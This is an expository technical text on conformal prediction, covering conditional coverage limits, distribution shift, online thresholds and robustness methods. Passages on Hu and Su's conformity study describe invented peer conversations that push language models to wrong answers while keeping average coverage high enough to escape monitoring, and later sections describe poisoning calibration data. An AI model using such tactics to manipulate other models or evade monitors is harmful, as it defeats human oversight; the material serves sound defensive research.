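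But the probability that n labelled cases contain the inserted pair is at most nε, which is one in a million for 1,000 cases and an ε of one in a billion. The data are therefore almost always the same as they would have been without the insertion, so the method must also include y with probability at least 1 − α − nε on unaltered data. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability must be at least 1 − α. The argument works for every x and y, and for every continuous input distribution, including those where classification is easy.

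Stored photographs are technically discrete, because they have a finite number of pixels and each pixel has a finite number of possible values. This doesn't help in practice, because a new photograph almost never matches one in the calibration set.

Coverage for each input may also not be the right goal for images. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* points out that a photograph of a dog always has the label "dog", so the label is not random once the photograph is fixed. The paper considers coverage for each class a more natural aim for such data.

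### What remains possible

A user can still get coverage for groups of inputs, such as patients from each hospital, by choosing the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately. The groups can also depend on the input and the class together, an approach called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group needs the same minimum number of calibration cases, and coverage can still vary within a group.

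Raising the coverage target to 1 − αδ gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that contains at least a share δ of all inputs, even if we don't know which groups matter. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the target is 99.5%, so the sets miss at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if all these misses fell in one group with 5% of the inputs, coverage there would be at least 90%. The higher target makes the sets much larger and requires at least 199 calibration cases.

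For numerical predictions from continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee gives shorter intervals on average than simple strategies of this kind would if the true distribution were known. Because no two cases share an input, a group defined by its inputs could consist of exactly the cases with unusual labels. A method that covers every large enough group must cover those labels too.

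In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) instead aim for even coverage across two measurements of each input, the model's confidence and the trust score. The trust score is the inverse of the nearest-neighbour score described earlier, computed for the predicted class with k = 1, so a low value means that x lies closer to another class than to the predicted one. They chose this pair because standard sets most often miss the true class when the model is confidently wrong, and high confidence with low trust is a sign of that. Their method replaces the constant threshold with a polynomial in the two measurements, fitted so that about 90% of scores fall below it across the full range of both.

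The table compares standard prediction sets with the paper's at a target of 90% coverage. Both use APS scores without the random term. "LT" marks versions of the datasets with a long tail of rare classes. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of places. The last two columns give the average difference from 90% coverage in percentage points, first across groups with similar confidence and trust, then across classes.

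| Dataset | Average set size | Difference across confidence and trust | Difference across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.32 → 22.36 | 6.35 → 4.37 | 7.23 → 6.02 |
| ImageNet-LT | 50.35 → 58.64 | 4.47 → 2.21 | 8.32 → 7.92 |
| Places365 | 14.17 → 15.98 | 5.78 → 4.38 | 4.99 → 4.98 |
| Places365-LT | 43.46 → 37.07 | 5.55 → 1.72 | 5.34 → 5.65 |

Coverage became more even across confidence and trust on all four datasets. Kaur and colleagues write that this doesn't require significantly larger sets, but on ImageNet the sets became five times as large. Coverage across classes clearly improved only on the two ImageNet datasets. On Places365, dividing the inputs into bins by confidence and trust and calibrating each bin separately worked better than the polynomial, reducing the difference to 2.40 points with smaller sets, which had an average of 12.76 classes. The polynomial version doesn't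 guarantee coverage in each bin, and the method may not help at all where the trust score predicts the model's mistakes poorly.

The method was also tested on clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, without using the patients' skin types. Coverage for the worst-covered skin type rose from 86% to 87%, a change no larger than the measurement error, and the average prediction set grew from 27.3 to 30.2 conditions. Calibrating each skin type separately left the worst coverage at 86%.

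## When test cases differ from the calibration data

The coverage guarantee applies only to new cases that are exchangeable with the calibration cases. If true classes score higher than they did in the calibration set, coverage falls below the target. If they score lower, coverage rises and the sets are larger than necessary. A user who never learns the true classes of new cases may not notice either change.

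Drift is the most familiar reason that test cases differ from the calibration data. For example, as a camera's lens gets dirtier, the classifier gives the true class lower probabilities, so scores rise and coverage falls month by month.

A calibration set can also be unrepresentative from the start. If it leaves out the photographs that experts couldn't agree on, which are the hardest cases, the threshold is too low for ordinary use. The threshold is also too low if the calibration set is a public benchmark whose questions were in the model's training data. A benchmark built from questions that earlier models got wrong has unusually high scores, which make the threshold too high and the sets for ordinary questions too large.

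Updating the model can lower coverage even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and gives the true class a probability of at least 0.28 in 90% of cases, so the LAC threshold for α = 0.1 is 0.72. An update raises accuracy to 85% but makes the classifier almost certain of every answer, including the wrong ones. With the old threshold, coverage falls from 90% to 85%. The user has to recalibrate after every update, which is difficult if a company changes the model behind its interface without notice.

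Deliberate attacks reduce coverage the most. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) altered CIFAR-10 photographs to mislead the network, using changes too small for people to notice. Coverage fell from 90% to about 30%.

### Weighting the calibration cases

If the user knows how the inputs have changed, weights can restore the guarantee. The method, which Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas published in 2019, assumes covariate shift. This means that the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each class for a given input does not. Each calibration case gets the weight

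w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x),

which is the likelihood ratio of its input under the new and old distributions. The threshold for a new input x is the smallest calibration score t that satisfies

(total weight of calibration cases with scores ≤ t) ≥ (1 − α) · (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule, with n + 1 on the right. The proof changes very little. If we see the n + 1 cases in no particular order, the probability that a given case is the new one is proportional to its weight, instead of being 1/(n + 1) for every case. The threshold uses these weighted probabilities.

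Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration photographs show animals by day and 100 by night, but the camera will take half its pictures at night. A threshold of 0.80 covers 93% of the day cases and 63% of the night cases, which averages to 90% in the calibration set but only 78% in use. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day cases and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night cases. Weighting raises the threshold to 0.95, which covers 98% of day cases and 82% of night cases, so coverage in use returns to 90%. Coverage at night is still below the target because the guarantee applies to the average over day and night cases.

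Weighting also makes the threshold less reliable. The 100 night photographs carry half the total weight, so by a standard rule of thumb the 1,000 weighted cases give a threshold about as reliable as one from 360 equally weighted cases. If the calibration set contained no night photographs, weighting could not correct the threshold for them.

In practice, the user has to estimate the ratio, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. One way is to train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, which requires no class labels. If the two samples are equally large and this classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

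Podkopaev and Ramdas adapted the method to label shift in 2021. In label shift, the class frequencies change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, a flu outbreak might raise the share of patients with flu from 5% to 20% without changing the symptoms of flu. Each case's weight is the new frequency of its class divided by the old one, which gives 0.20/0.05 = 4 for flu and 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 for everything else. The new case's weight depends on the candidate class, so the threshold differs slightly between candidates.

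The new class frequencies can be estimated without labelling any new cases, even if the classifier returns only a class and no score. Suppose that, on labelled data, a classifier returns "flu" for 90% of patients with flu and 10% of the others. If it returns "flu" for 26% of new patients, the share π of them with flu satisfies 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.26, so π is 20%.

A separate threshold for each class, as in the previous section, guarantees coverage for any mixture of classes, so these weights are unnecessary. However, it also makes the prediction sets larger.

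### Bounds for unknown changes

Even if the user doesn't know how the data have changed, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions limits how far coverage can fall. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case comes from another, coverage is at least 1 − α minus this distance. For example, if 5% of new photographs come from an unfamiliar camera and the rest are as before, the distance is at most 0.05. With a target of 90%, coverage is then at least 85%, whatever the photographs from the unfamiliar camera look like.

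*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023) extended this idea to data with any kind of dependence or drift. The user gives each calibration case a fixed weight, and the new case has weight 1. If w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight that belongs to case i, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ).

Here Z is the list of all n + 1 cases, Zⁱ is the same list with case i and the new case swapped, and d_TV is the total variation distance. For exchangeable data, every distance is zero. If the data drift slowly, recent cases have the smallest distances, so giving them more weight reduces the possible loss of coverage. These weights differ from likelihood ratios because the user chooses them in advance, without knowing the new distribution.

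Total variation distance can greatly overstate the loss of coverage. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an interface starts rounding the scores of new cases to two decimal places. The rounded scores fall on 101 values that unrounded scores take with probability zero, so the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. But coverage hardly changes, because rounding changes each score by at most 0.005.

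*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) removes this problem by comparing the probabilities of intervals instead of all possible events. Intervals are enough because coverage depends only on whether a score is below the threshold. The resulting distance, a modified Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is never larger than total variation. In the rounding example it is 0.01, so a 90% target guarantees at least 89% coverage.

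Both bounds require a limit on a distance that the user can seldom measure. Estimating it takes labelled cases from the new distribution, and a user with enough of those can recalibrate instead. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such results for conformal prediction debatable. The bounds are most useful when the user knows the limit without having to estimate the distance. For instance, a user who knows that at most 2% of cases come from a new source can aim for 92% coverage and be sure of 90%.

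### Updating the threshold online

If the true class becomes known after each prediction, the user can adjust the threshold continuously. A simple rule is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the set in round t missed the true class and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore stays level when there is one miss for every nine successes. Gibbs and Candès proposed a similar rule in 2021 that adjusts the error level instead of the threshold.

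The guarantee follows from adding up the threshold's steps, which after T rounds total η times (number of misses − αT). If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. Below 0 every set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the threshold rises. At 1 or above every set contains every class, so the next round can't be a miss and the threshold falls. The total movement is therefore at most 1 + η, so the share of misses differs from α by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). With η = 0.05, that bound is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.21 points after 10,000.

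This argument uses no probability, so it works for any sequence of cases, even one an opponent chose. But it gives no guarantee for any particular case. With exchangeable data, split conformal prediction covers the 500th new case with probability at least 90%, averaged over the possible data. The online rule guarantees only that about 90% of a long series of sets contain the true class, and the misses can occur in a row. If the scores of true classes suddenly jump from below 0.6 to about 0.9, a rule with a threshold of 0.6 misses seven cases in a row before the threshold is high enough to include the true class again.

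Coverage can also meet its long-run target when the sets are uninformative. If a label-only classifier is right 85% of the time and its errors occur at random, the rule has to return all classes in about a third of rounds to reach 90%. Which inputs get these full sets depends on recent errors, not on how hard the inputs are.

Many deployed systems get no feedback on whether their predictions were right. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), Skalse, Pona and colleagues study a setting where the system can either output a prediction set or request the true label in each round, but not both. One example is a lightweight safety monitor for a language model that either judges an input itself or passes it to a person. Their method requests labels at random and uses each one to evaluate every threshold on a list, including thresholds it did not use. It then chooses thresholds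 at random, favouring those that covered the true class with small sets.

For a target β and T rounds, expected coverage is at least β minus a term proportional to 1/T^(1/3), counting each label request as a miss. This holds even if an opponent chooses the data, as long as they do so before the first round. The method requests labels in an expected 10% of rounds over 1,000 rounds, or 1% over a million. With 100 candidate thresholds and the recommended settings, Skalse and colleagues' regret bound limits the shortfall in coverage to 5.3 percentage points over a million rounds, but only to 53 points over 1,000. They found that actual coverage can be higher than the bound, but the guarantee is too weak to rely on for short runs.

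### Language models under social pressure

Language models often work in groups and read each other's answers. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested what happens when a user calibrates a model on answers it gives alone, then lets it read others' answers at test time. They ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA. Before each test question, the model read an invented six-turn conversation in which its "peers" all gave the same wrong answer.

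With LAC scores and a 90% target, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. With a 95% target, it fell to about 86%. Coverage rose to about 94% when the peers all gave the right answer or disagreed with each other. In one run at the 90% target, the wrong answers removed the true answer from the set in 19.8% of cases and added it in 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

Coverage fell much more for questions the models were unsure about. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and looked at the tenth of questions whose true answers had been just likely enough to enter the set. Coverage of these questions fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker can find such questions without knowing the answers. When the peers gave wrong answers only on the 10% of questions where the system was least confident, coverage of that group fell from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%,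 so someone monitoring the average might not notice.

The effect varied widely between models. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when they answered alone, but pressure lowered the probability of the true answer by an average of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. Coverage for a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was 63%, no better than for most of the small models. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures don't show how current frontier models would behave.

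Hu and Su tested four remedies:

| Remedy | Result under pressure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | no change | the questions are the same, so every weight is 1 |
| Separate threshold for each model | coverage of 61% to 90% | three of the four models miss the target |
| α = 0.05 instead of 0.1 | the vulnerable tenth is 21 points below target instead of 43 | sets grow from 2.4 to 3.3 of the four options |
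| Calibration on answers given under pressure | coverage of 90% | sets grow to 3.1 options, and the user must anticipate the pressure |

The first result holds only if the input is the question alone. If the input includes the conversation, its distribution has clearly changed, and the likelihood ratios would no longer all be 1. Hu and Su reply that the attacker can change the conversation after seeing the user's estimate of the ratio, so the user has no fixed new distribution to weight towards.

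Calibration under pressure works because it makes the calibration data resemble the test cases again, but the larger sets can defeat the purpose of the system. Under one proposed safety rule, a system acts alone when its set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a person. The system acted alone on 44.6% of questions without pressure, but on 3.6% after calibration under pressure. With the original calibration, the rule could be dangerous. Among questions where pressure changed the top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer in 12% of cases for the averaged system and 71% for the larger Qwen model.

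APS seemed to resist the pressure only because its sets contained practically all four options from the start. LAC relied on very small probabilities. Its threshold, which the four models shared, admitted any answer with a probability of at least 0.0004. Even without pressure, the models on average gave the true answer a probability below 0.001 for about 12% of questions. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would therefore have put all four options in every set.

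### Smoothing against perturbed inputs

Some methods are proven to keep coverage at least 1 − α when an attacker changes each new input slightly, for example by altering pixels. The user chooses a radius r, and the guarantee holds for any change of size up to r. Size is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.25 allows every value to change by about 0.0045 at once, slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

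A network's output can change sharply over such a distance, and for a large network the worst case is hard to compute. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. The user makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and averages the network's outputs. If two images are close together, the distributions of their noisy copies largely overlap, so their averages can't differ much, whichever network is used.

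To see how much they can differ, take an event that either happens or doesn't for each noisy copy, such as "the network gives fox a probability of at least 0.3". Suppose it happens for a share p of the copies. An attacker then moves the image by r, which moves the whole cloud by r. The event that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that direction, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The move brings the centre r/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the share after the attack is at least

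Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For p = 0.9 and r/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is also about 0.78. An event that happened for 90% of the noisy copies therefore still happens for at least 78% of them after the attack. More noise improves the bound by making r/σ smaller, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, so the network has to train on noisy images.

The same bound applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1. Gendler and colleagues used this in 2022 to build the first robust version of conformal prediction, called RSCP. They average the nonconformity score over noisy copies of each image, apply Φ⁻¹ to the average, calibrate as usual and then raise the threshold by r/σ. For example, if r/σ is 0.5, a threshold of 0.80 on the averaged score becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) + 0.5) = 0.91. If the set for the unaltered image would have contained the true class,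 the enlarged set for the altered image also contains it.

### The cost of a finite number of noisy copies

This proof needs the exact average over infinitely many noisy copies, but any real computation uses a finite sample. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the 2022 guarantee therefore fails in practice. Bounding the sampling error for every calibration case at once is hard because the chance that some bound fails grows with the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and 99.9% confidence in each independent bound, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

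They solve this by using the sampled average itself as the score. Each case gets fresh noise, so the scores are still exchangeable and calibration needs no correction. Only the comparison between the original and altered versions of the new image needs an allowance for sampling error. With 256 noisy copies and their settings, the allowance is 0.116, and it applies twice. In the example above, the first allowance raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.916, adding r/σ raises it to 0.970, and the second allowance raises it to 1.086. No score exceeds 1, so every class enters the set.

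This also happened in their experiments, where the corrected method, at a target of 90%, returned all 10 classes on CIFAR-10 and all 100 on CIFAR-100 with a radius of 0.125, and all 1,000 on ImageNet with a radius of 0.25. Yan and colleagues then replaced each score, before smoothing, with its rank among 500 held-out cases and applied a steep S-shaped function, which pushed most values close to 0 or 1. The average set fell to 2.29 classes on CIFAR-10 and 26.1 on CIFAR-100, or 18.3 with a network trained for the purpose. On ImageNet, it fell to 59.1 with a tighter bound on the sampling error. Using 4,096 copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.82 classes.

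*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) criticised RSCP for considering only the mean of the noisy scores and introduced CAS, which uses their whole distribution. This gives tighter bounds and smaller sets, but the sets grow quickly as the number of noisy copies per image falls below about 2,000.

### Certifying a yes-or-no event

In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) reduce the number of copies by turning each noisy score into a yes or no. Their method, BinCP, includes a class if its softmax probability is at least τ for at least a share p of the noisy copies. They fix p at 0.6 and use the calibration set to find the highest τ at which enough true classes pass. To protect against an attack, they lower the required share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). When r/σ = 0.5, the required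 share falls from 60% to 40%.

This calculation depends only on p and r/σ, so the user does it once for the whole dataset. CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration case, each new case, or both. Yes-or-no results also have an exact confidence interval, which is usually narrower than the general bounds for averages. On CIFAR-10, BinCP produces small sets with about 150 copies per image. On ImageNet at a target of 90%, CAS returned nearly all 1,000 classes even with 2,000 copies, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared set sizes at a target of 85%.

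BinCP still relies on a continuous score, even though its certificate is binary. Because softmax probabilities are continuous, calibration can set τ wherever coverage meets the target. The method reduces each copy to a yes or no only after τ is set.

The certificate would also work with a classifier that returns only a label. The event could be "the classifier returns fox", and the score of a class would be the share of noisy copies given a different label. The copies of a borderline photograph would get several different labels, while those of an easy one would nearly always get the same label. Noise would therefore turn labels into a graded score, much as repeated sampling does for a language model. Classes that the classifier never returns would still tie.

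In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) used only one noisy copy of each image. Their method, RCP1, applies the bound directly to the probability that the set contains the true class. If the user calibrates on noisy images at a target of 90%, coverage under an attack with r/σ = 0.5 is at least 78%, as in the calculation above. To guarantee 90% under attack, the user raises the target to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5), or 96.3%. Coverage varies from image to image, but the bound is a convex function of coverage, so average coverage after the attack is at least the bound computed from average coverage before it.

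The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, σ = 0.5 and a target of 90%.

| Radius r | CAS, 2,000 copies | BinCP, 2,000 copies | RCP1, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.77 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 10.00 |

With 150 copies instead of 2,000, BinCP's sets at a radius of 0.25 averaged about 3.8 classes, almost the same as RCP1's. RCP1's sets in the last row contain ten classes because the calibration set was too small. At a radius of 0.75, RCP1 has to calibrate at 99.7%, which takes about 370 cases, and the experiment used only about 200.

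RCP1's main advantage is speed. On ImageNet with a large vision transformer, processing 1,000 images took 33 seconds with one noisy copy per image and 71 minutes with 128. But its sets depend on a single random draw, so they vary more from run to run than BinCP's. Its guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. On ImageNet with a ResNet, the sets averaged 34 classes at a radius of 0.25 and 98 at 0.5.

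This protection makes prediction sets larger even when nobody attacks. At a radius of 0.25, both BinCP and RCP1 covered about 96% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images instead of 90%, which required larger sets. The guarantee also applies only to changes within the chosen radius. Rotating a photograph or switching cameras usually changes the pixel values by much more, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski note that their method's robustness has no established link to distribution shift.

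### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker can also tamper with the calibration set. Replacing hard cases with easy ones lowers the threshold and coverage, while false labels usually raise the threshold and make the sets larger.

If the attacker can change at most m of the n calibration cases, coverage is still at least (k − m)/(n + 1), because changing m scores can't bring the k-th smallest score below the original (k − m)-th smallest. With 1,000 cases, a target of 90% and ten altered cases, the bound is 891/1001, or 89.0%. Using the score in position k + m as the threshold restores the original guarantee.

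Altering a few calibration cases makes little difference when scores are finely graded, but it can change every set when the classifier returns only a label. Suppose such a classifier is right on 895 of the 1,000 calibration cases. Every set then contains all classes, because the classifier needs to be right on 901. If an attacker replaces six of its errors with easy cases, it reaches 901, so every set contains only the returned label and coverage drops from 100% to about 89.5%.
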